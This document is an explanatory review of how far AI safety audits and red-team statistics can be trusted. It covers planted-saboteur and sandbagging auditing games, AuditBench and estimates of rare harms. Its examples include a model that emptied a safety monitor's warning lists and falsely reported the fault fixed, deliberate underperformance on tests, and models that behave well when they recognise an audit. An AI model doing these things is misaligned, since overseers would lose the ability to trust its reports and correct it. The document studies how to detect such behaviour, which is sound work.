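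The agent alone exposed only one of the three. Its scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the evidence was lost when the agent combined them. Suppose the average transcript scores 2 on a ten-point scale of misbehaviour, and 10 of the 2,100 contain blatant sabotage and score 10. Those 10 transcripts raise the average by only about 0.04. All five models, including the sound ones, also misbehaved in scattered ways more often than Anthropic's released models do, which would easily hide a difference of that size.

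Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one incriminating transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem as fixed. A normal average is therefore poor evidence against a rare but serious fault. Readers of an audit report can learn more from the worst few transcripts and from knowing whether a person read them.

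### What three out of three proves

A perfect score on three models sounds better than it is. If the audit catches any given saboteur with probability *s*, it catches three in a row with probability *s*³. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value of *s* that would give a perfect score only 2.5% of the time:

*s*³ = 0.025, so *s* = 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

The audit's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 29%. The same reasoning applies to the two sound models. If the false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of clearing both is (1 − *f*)², which equals 0.025 when *f* is about 0.84. The data are compatible with an audit that wrongly flags 84% of sound models. Larger exercises narrow the range slowly, even when the auditors make no mistakes:

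| Models of each kind, all judged correctly | Sensitivity could be as low as | False-positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 35 | 90% | 10% |

Bowman's score is still unlikely to be luck. Someone who flagged models at random would get all five right at most about 3.5% of the time, or 10% of the time if they knew that there were three saboteurs. The exercise is decent evidence that the audit can tell overt saboteurs from sound models, but weak evidence of how reliably it does so.

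One success is enough to prove the claim in the study's title, that auditing can catch an overt saboteur. Treutlein and colleagues go further and conclude that their results suggest the audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. That conclusion is about the audit's sensitivity, and an audit with a sensitivity of 29% would miss about seven in ten saboteurs. Even the 29% figure assumes that the three models are like a random sample of overt saboteurs. The team trained all three from the same base model with similar methods, so the real uncertainty is greater.

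Most of the limits that the team lists concern the kind of fault, and none concerns the small number of models. Sabotage that looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and a model that recognised the audit might behave well until it was over. The saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to expose. However, the sound models' scattered misbehaviour made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The team says the automated agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call the study preliminary, which describes its strength better than their conclusion about current models does.

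### AuditBench and its ten guesses

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger collection of 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into a model in four ways. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the audits are cheap to repeat. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

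The agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best tool. With that tool, another AI supplies a wide variety of raw text fragments, and the model continues them instead of answering questions.

Every model the agent examined had a planted fault, and the instructions told the agent so. Because the agent never had to decide whether a model was faulty, these percentages aren't the sensitivity of an audit in the usual sense. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from the results either.

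The scoring is also generous. At the end of a run the agent submits up to ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. If the agent always used all ten and never got more than one right, a 58% success rate would mean that fewer than 6% of its guesses were correct. A developer who followed up every guess would then investigate about 16 wrong ones for each right one.

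With ten guesses, the agent can also match some behaviours by luck. A fixed list of ten common chatbot faults, written without looking at any model, would score 29% if it happened to match 4 of the 14 behaviours. The grader accepts only guesses that strongly imply the planted behaviour, which makes lucky matches rarer, but a run without access to the model would show how much of the 35.5% comes from guessing. The scoring can also understate what the agent found, because it gives no credit for quirks the underlying model had before anyone planted anything.

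Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. This variation makes the headline figure of 35.5% less precise. Each set of tools had 896 runs, and if those were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If all the runs on a given behaviour succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would in effect have only 14 data points, one per behaviour, and the margin would be about 25 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, and an audit for a behaviour outside the benchmark could easily do much better or worse than the average.

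How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered just as much. They trained half the models on documents that describe the behaviour and half on conversations that demonstrate it. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. Given its overall rate of 58%, it must have averaged about 31% on the rest. Continuing raw text closely resembles training on documents, so part of the tool's success probably comes from how the researchers trained those models. On the hardest group, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

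Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. One tool, which adjusts the model's internal signals and is meant to make its answers more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. The agent also ignored a useful tool, never trying the basic version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A long list of techniques in an audit report is therefore not good evidence that the audit was likely to catch a fault.

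### False alarms on sound models

Exercises that include sound models have had some discouraging results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones, and could give the sound ones odd habits that might mislead the auditors. To win, the auditors had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every sound model, and support each accusation with clear evidence.

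After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three sound models. In a second phase, they could also train the models, and they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

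With three false alarms in three, the same calculation used for Bowman's three catches puts the false-positive rate at 29% or more under those conditions. Taylor and colleagues are more cautious and say that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The two exercises don't contradict each other, because Bowman's used saboteurs that nobody had trained to avoid detection, while in Taylor's a team was trying to mislead the auditors.

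A November 2026 exercise with a much stronger auditor shows that a high catch rate can come with many false alarms. Liu and Yang took 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare and planted one flaw in each, such as treating a known risk factor as protective. They mixed in 8 models without planted flaws and had GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times, with access only to its predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on any one model always agreed, so this is effectively 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. Counting all 72 runs as independent would have put the lower end at about 88%.

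GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without planted flaws. If any listed problem counts as a flag, the false positive rate is 88% and the likelihood ratio of a flag is only about 1.1, so a flag is almost no evidence of a planted flaw. The order of the list was much more informative. When GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. On models without one, the first problem passed a check against the model's actual behaviour in only 6 of 24 runs. Flagging a model only when the first problem passes that check would give a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. That rule comes from looking at these results, so it would need testing on new models.

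The exercise has other limits. These models are far simpler than chatbots, the flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A short program written to look for the same three kinds found all 24. Most of the auditor's unconfirmed complaints also described real but small flaws, since a model without a planted flaw can still have natural ones.

An exercise can make the trade-off explicit by first fixing a tolerable false-positive rate and then reporting the catch rate. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) does this for agents that look for malicious retraining of a model. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious cases while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 56. If one retrained model in 100 is malicious, about 36% of the models it flags will be malicious. With no false alarms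 allowed, the same agent caught only 6.2%. An agent that could only question the models caught 1.4% at the 1% false-positive rate, barely more than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to these exercises is that nobody knows whether planted faults are as hard to find as ones that arise by accident. If planted faults are easier to find, the measured sensitivity is too high. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, because training a model intensively on one behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted faults could instead be harder to find. A model that had worked out for itself that it should underperform might reason about it where auditors could read it, whereas one trained directly to underperform has no need to.

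In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection with 61 small models and three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that most versions showed it about equally often. The success of tools that look inside a model still varied widely between versions. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how natural faults arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards, which is the usual practice. The models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the ones companies audit, but the result is a good reason to distrust a catch rate based on one planting method.

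Realism doesn't always make a planted fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. One published set of models had learned to answer "yes" or "no" and could no longer explain a decision when an auditor asked. When the researchers planted the same hidden rules in a gentler way, the models' general abilities recovered. In the models that recovered most, one of the tools for inspecting a model's internals also got better at uncovering the rule. The paper recommends checking that a planted-fault model shows the fault when it should, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise writes and processes text much like the original.

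Some of the first models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained ended an answer by inventing the user's next message, because of an error in the training data. In the worst case, this happened in 66.3% of responses to a set of test prompts. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If the team had missed the error, auditors could have told those models apart by a defect unrelated to the planted behaviour.

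The bias can go in either direction, so no standard correction will turn a catch rate for planted faults into one for natural faults. The most practical answer is to plant faults in many ways and report the results separately, as AuditBench does, so that readers can see the range. Failures are also easier to interpret than successes. An audit that misses a blatant planted fault will probably miss subtler natural ones, but catching the blatant fault doesn't show that it would catch the subtler ones. The automated agent's failure to expose two overt saboteurs is therefore more informative than Bowman's success in exposing three.

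Auditors can also be tested on faults that nobody planted. In 2026, *how good are slop vestigators* tested twelve AI models on a case in which OpenAI's agents had been using a message board on an obscure German wiki. The models were given the site's logs and asked to work out what had happened. A separate group of human researchers had already published a report on the message board. A list of 38 findings from that report served as the reference standard, and the best models covered up to 51% of them.

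The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4% overall, below the 48.6% of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it was worse at choosing what to put in a report of limited length. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused the task. The incident was real, but the exercise loses some of the certainty of a planted fault because the human investigators may have missed things, and a model that found them would get no credit. All the logs came from a site where something had gone wrong, so the exercise also can't show how often these models would report an incident that never happened.

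## How much a clean result or a single failure proves

Most evaluation reports concern models in which nobody has planted a fault. Testers send the model a few hundred harmful requests and report that it gave no harmful replies, or one. How much either result proves depends on how many requests they sent, how similar the requests were, and how often a dangerous model would have failed the same test. Readers can estimate much of this with simple arithmetic.

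### The rule of three

Suppose a model replies harmfully to each test prompt with probability *p*, independently of its other replies. The chance of no harmful replies to *n* prompts is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Any rate above 3/*n* would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is a one-sided 95% upper bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper for doctors by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

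Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Zero harmful replies gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one reply in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful replies. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show this.

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known harm rate passes clean:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
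|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. Sets of this size can rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, but a model that does harm once in 1,000 replies still has a fair chance of passing.

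If the person or program marking the replies catches only 80% of the harmful ones, a clean result limits only the rate of harmful replies that the marker would notice. Dividing that bound by 0.8 gives the bound for all harmful replies, which for 520 prompts raises it from 0.57% to 0.72%. The bound also covers only requests like those in the test, which may differ from what users send.

### How far a clean result should move belief

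An upper bound doesn't show how much safer the model looks than it did before the test. The likelihood ratio does, but it requires two rates. Let q1 be the chance that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0 the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. An unsafe model passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − q1)^n and an acceptable one with probability (1 − q0)^n. Dividing one by the other gives:

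likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

A clean result is good evidence that a model is acceptable if an unsafe model would be much less likely to produce it, so that the ratio of the unsafe model's probability to the acceptable model's is well below 1. Kaur assumes that an acceptable model does harm half as often as an unsafe one. If an unsafe model does harm on 1 in 100 prompts, the ratio for a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.073, and a reader who started with even odds should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 7%. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 49%, almost unchanged from the initial 50%.

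Kaur assumed these harm rates from sparse published estimates and didn't measure any model's rate. Kaur works at the research arm of a security firm, which might benefit if developers had to test more. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and recalculating the figures here gives the same results.

The choice of q0 matters as much as the choice of q1. If an acceptable model never does the harm, q0 is zero and the likelihood ratio is the chance that an unsafe model gets a clean result. For an unsafe model with a rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is then 0.59 instead of 0.77. A report that includes a likelihood ratio should therefore include both rates.

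Skilled red-teaming can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur illustrates this with made-up success rates. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence if the unsafe rate were 1 in 1,000. But if the same team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would lower the ratio only to 0.13. Real reports seldom include these success rates.

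In this calculation, a trial is a whole campaign. An attacker who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting the messages as 100 trials would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

Planted-fault exercises can supply both q1, the procedure's sensitivity, and q0, its false-positive rate. The audit at Anthropic that caught three saboteurs out of three could have a sensitivity as low as 29%. If it did, and it never flagged a sound model, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.71. That is weaker evidence than 520 clean prompts provide against a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, where the ratio is about 0.59.

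### How much evidence the costs require

How low the likelihood ratio needs to be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release makes sense only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. Because the odds after a test are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, the requirement is:

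likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × odds before the test)

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds, so the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. That takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The rarity of the harm affects these numbers more than its severity does. They grow tenfold when the harm is ten times rarer, but only double when the regulator considers an unsafe release 10,000 times as bad as a delay.

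The amount of testing required can depend mostly on the starting odds. If the regulator instead began with a 1% chance that the model was unsafe, two clean prompts would be enough at the 1-in-100 rate. A developer confident in its own model could honestly pass this rule with almost no testing, so someone else should probably set the starting odds before the results come in.

The rule also treats releasing an acceptable model as harmless. That assumption is hard to defend for serious harms, because an acceptable model in Kaur's set-up still does the harm half as often as an unsafe one. A regulator could instead compare the unsafe model with one that does the harm a hundredth as often, which would also make each clean prompt stronger evidence that a model is acceptable.

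If a harm is rare enough, testers can't run enough prompts to give strong evidence that a model is safe. For example, if they can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe once the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Nobody has measured the rates of particular dangers, so Kaur doesn't claim that any are that rare, but argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for any that are.

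### Related prompts count for less

People who write test sets often start from a few dozen templates and vary the wording. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so 25 versions provide less information than 25 unrelated requests. The usual correction is:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family. The correlation ρ is 0 if replies within a family are unrelated and 1 if they always match. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

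Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family. With the same inputs, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, so the approximation overstates how much correlation weakens the evidence in this case. If correlation were so strong that all the prompts in a family always succeeded or failed together, the 520 prompts would count as 21 and the bound would be about 13%.

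A published result can also be ambiguous about what it counts. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.1%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses out of 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%. The card doesn't give the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

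Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields to prevent this kind of confusion. A reader with limited patience could look for these:

| What the report should state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The unit of a trial (prompt, reply or whole campaign) | Readers may count one campaign as hundreds of trials |
| The exact number of trials and of harmful results | Nobody can calculate a bound |
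| Replies per prompt, and how alike the prompts are | The sample looks larger than it is |
| How often the procedure elicits harm from a model known to be unsafe, and from an acceptable one | A clean result has no likelihood ratio |
| The required likelihood ratio, with the costs and starting odds behind it | The developer can choose a standard after seeing the results |
| The strongest claim that the design supports | "No harmful outputs observed" passes for "safe" |

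In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts needed to interpret the counts.

### What one failure proves

One confirmed harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, however many other trials are clean. The main doubt is whether the failure is real. If testers would mistakenly confirm a failure 5% of the time in a model incapable of it, a confirmed failure has a likelihood ratio of about 20. Reproducing the failure and having a second person check the output make such mistakes less likely and raise the ratio.

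A single failure is poor evidence about how often the behaviour happens. One harmful reply in 520 independent prompts gives a 95% interval for the rate from about 1 in 20,500 to 1 in 94. The reader can't calculate this interval without knowing the number of prompts.

Kaur compares the evidence from a clean run with the evidence from a single harmful reply, but the comparison is easy to misread. The table below shows the same comparison recalculated for 520 prompts, again on the assumption that an acceptable model gives harmful replies half as often as an unsafe one.

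| Unsafe model's harm rate | Likelihood ratio of no harmful replies | Likelihood ratio of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.9 |

In the top two rows, one harmful reply is evidence that the model is *acceptable*. At a rate of 1 in 100, an unsafe model would average 5.2 harmful replies in 520 prompts and an acceptable one 2.6, so an acceptable model is more likely to give exactly one. The evidence favours the unsafe model only when there are four or more harmful replies.

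Kaur's table gives the size of each effect but not its direction, so a single failure at the 1-in-100 rate looks like strong evidence of danger. Kaur notes in the text that the direction changes, but also presents it as surprising that a clean run at this rate carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm. This is less surprising than it sounds, because both results favour the safer hypothesis at that rate. A clean run outweighs a single failure that favours the less safe hypothesis only when the unsafe rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

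All of this assumes that some amount of the harm is acceptable, as it may well be for rude replies. But a reader may decide that an acceptable model never gives working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. Then q0 is zero, and one confirmed failure rules out the hypothesis that the model is acceptable, however many trials were clean.

### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

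Red teams often report an attack success rate, and developers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound. The rate is usually the share of attack goals that testers achieved, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, so testers can raise it by trying each goal more often.

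Huang and colleagues compared two ways to make a Llama 2 model answer harmful requests. One method succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. The first method generated eight replies for each of 49 combinations of sampling settings and counted only the best reply. If a request gets a harmful reply only 1% of the time, the probability of getting at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

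Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would draw a harmful reply. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, a smaller Llama 2 model had replied harmfully to 31% of 160 unaltered requests when asked once. They sent the same model each request 50 times, with more randomness in its replies, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who announces a new attack should first show that it works better than repeating the request.

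Repetition can also change which model looks safer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given a harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Errors by the AI judge that graded the answers could account for some of this increase. If every answer were harmless but the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would still flag 63% of requests at least once in 10,000 tries.

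Judges cause trouble in ordinary comparisons too. The expected success rate is:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two systems each give harmful replies half the time. A judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right about 80% of replies from either system, yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with these results, and cite a real case in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each type of attack.

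Sometimes the requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering was clearly against the rules in only one case, borderline in seven and clearly allowed in two. A high success rate on requests like these is weak evidence of danger.

Even a sound comparison needs a large sample. If one model's harm rate is 0.5% and another's is 1%, testers need about 3,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaur puts the chance at 23% with AdvBench's 520 prompts.

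Searching for a single failure is still worthwhile when nobody needs a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof", and their criticisms mostly don't apply to it. But how alarming a failure looks depends on how long testers searched for it, so the report has to include the effort. If testers sent similar, independent prompts and the first harmful reply came on the 1,000th, the harm rate is probably between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 270. If they learned from each attempt, no such calculation works, and the useful facts are how many people searched, for how long, with what access, and how many other searches failed.

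### Forecasting harms too rare to observe

Ruling out a harm rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Several research teams have tried to reduce that number by using information that a count of failures leaves out.

A test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, estimates the probability of a harmful reply to each test prompt, even when the model never gave one. It then uses the ten riskiest prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

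The forecast assumes that the risk from the worst prompt rises in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7%, or one in 60. Evaluators could therefore forecast this risk from a test of 1,000 prompts that produced no harmful replies.

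Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case, and 34% were too low. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The larger prompt sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones and contained the same kinds of prompt.

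In a later test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method works only if the regular pattern continues beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures.

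The second condition is easy to violate. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the forecast is extrapolated from the milder prompts alone. A larger set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. They built that experiment to make the method fail, but the toxic prompts came from ordinary use.

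One proposal is to retrain the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, but this doesn't necessarily make the model safer. In an experiment with optimised attacks, in which the model had to keep a password secret, retraining reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Without a safeguard that stops training from raising the risk, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

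Another approach makes the failure more common and then corrects for that. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They then count each harmful reply as a fraction of a failure, dividing by how much more likely the alteration made that reply. Suppose the original model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful reply, and the altered model has a 1 in 10 chance. Each time the reply appears, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. If it appears 50 times in 500 replies, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. These estimates generally agreed with brute-force counts and used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

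The same team found that the rate for one wording of a request does little to predict the rate for another. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They also accurately forecast the worst case among unseen requests, but because they had split the rewordings at random, almost every request appeared in some form in both halves. This made the forecast easier than one for new topics.

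A failure rate measured on an altered model can't be corrected to give the real model's rate when the two make different mistakes. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model that had learned to write more secure code. They reversed the effect of that training and pushed the model further in the same direction until failures became common, then measured those failures and extrapolated back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for rates close to 1 in 100,000. On one task, reweighting the altered model's replies gave an estimate 77 times too low, because that model never wrote the kind of faulty code that the trained one did. Extrapolation came within about 30% on that task but was 8 times too low on another.

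Reichherzer and colleagues tested one model with 8 billion parameters on fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Their method also needs the model's full word-by-word probabilities before and after training, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. They cite an earlier study that saw no cheating in 2,800 runs of a model trained against scheming. Their comment that "zero is not a rate" is a fair warning, since by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

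An estimator can also return zero when the true rate is well above zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Among the remaining methods, one that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized heavily, while a less biased one generally did best when both errors counted about equally. The models had only one to four layers, but auditors of larger models will face the same choice between methods. For a catastrophic harm, an overestimate that leads to extra testing is usually less harmful than an underestimate.

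These methods need fewer trials because they rely on assumptions that the test can't fully check. A high forecast is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but a low forecast is weaker evidence of safety than the same rate measured by a direct count.

### Audits that change course as they go

Human auditors rarely follow a fixed list of test cases. They look at the first few results, concentrate on whatever seems weak, and stop when they are satisfied or out of time. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. An auditor who checks the result after every case and stops at the first "significant" one will eventually find one even if the system is sound.

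Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a way round this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that its system is right at least 90% of the time on every sizeable group of cases, and the auditor suspects a group on which it is right only 70% of the time. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. After each case, the stake is multiplied by the probability of the result under the auditor's suspicion divided by its probability under the developer's claim:

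- a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.30 / 0.10 = 3;
- a right answer multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78.

If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20, however the auditor chooses the cases and whenever the auditor stops. Four wrong answers in the first nine cases would bring it to about 23, enough to reject the developer's claim.

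In simulations with a failing group, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reject the claim after 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their automated auditor learned which categories were weak and concentrated on them.

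Passing a system is harder than failing it. Zhou and colleagues set up a separate test for passing, in which the auditor must reject the claim that their strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of cases. They prove that the auditor can't usefully declare a pass before using the whole budget, because any procedure with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system before then also has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing one.

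How much a pass proves also depends on the auditor's sampling strategy. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weakness, because their plans were unlikely to find it. The statistics were correct, since those systems had passed those audits. To support the broader claim that no failing group exists, a pass must come from a strategy that would eventually find any such group.

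The experiments looked for weaknesses in groups that made up at least 5% of cases, so they don't show that the method works for rare harms. Betting doesn't make clean results count for more. Suppose an auditor wants to reject the claim that a model does harm at least once in 1,000 replies, and bets that it never does. Each clean reply multiplies the stake by 1 / 0.999, and a single harmful reply reduces it to zero. The stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 2,995 clean replies, the same number that the rule of three's formula requires. The auditor may check the results as often as they like, but still has to collect all 2,995.

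## Checking that test behaviour predicts behaviour in use

Even 2,995 clean replies are weak evidence of how a model will behave in use if users ask for quite different things, or if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. For any result, readers can ask whether the test measures the property that the report names, whether the test conditions resemble real use, and whether the model would have behaved the same way if it hadn't suspected a test. OpenAI has also compared some of its forecasts with what happened after release, which tests all three at once.

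### Whether the test measures the named property

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the property the testers want to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Honesty in a language model can't be observed directly either. If an honesty test consists of trivia questions, a model loses points both for lying and for not knowing the answers, so a low score could result from either.

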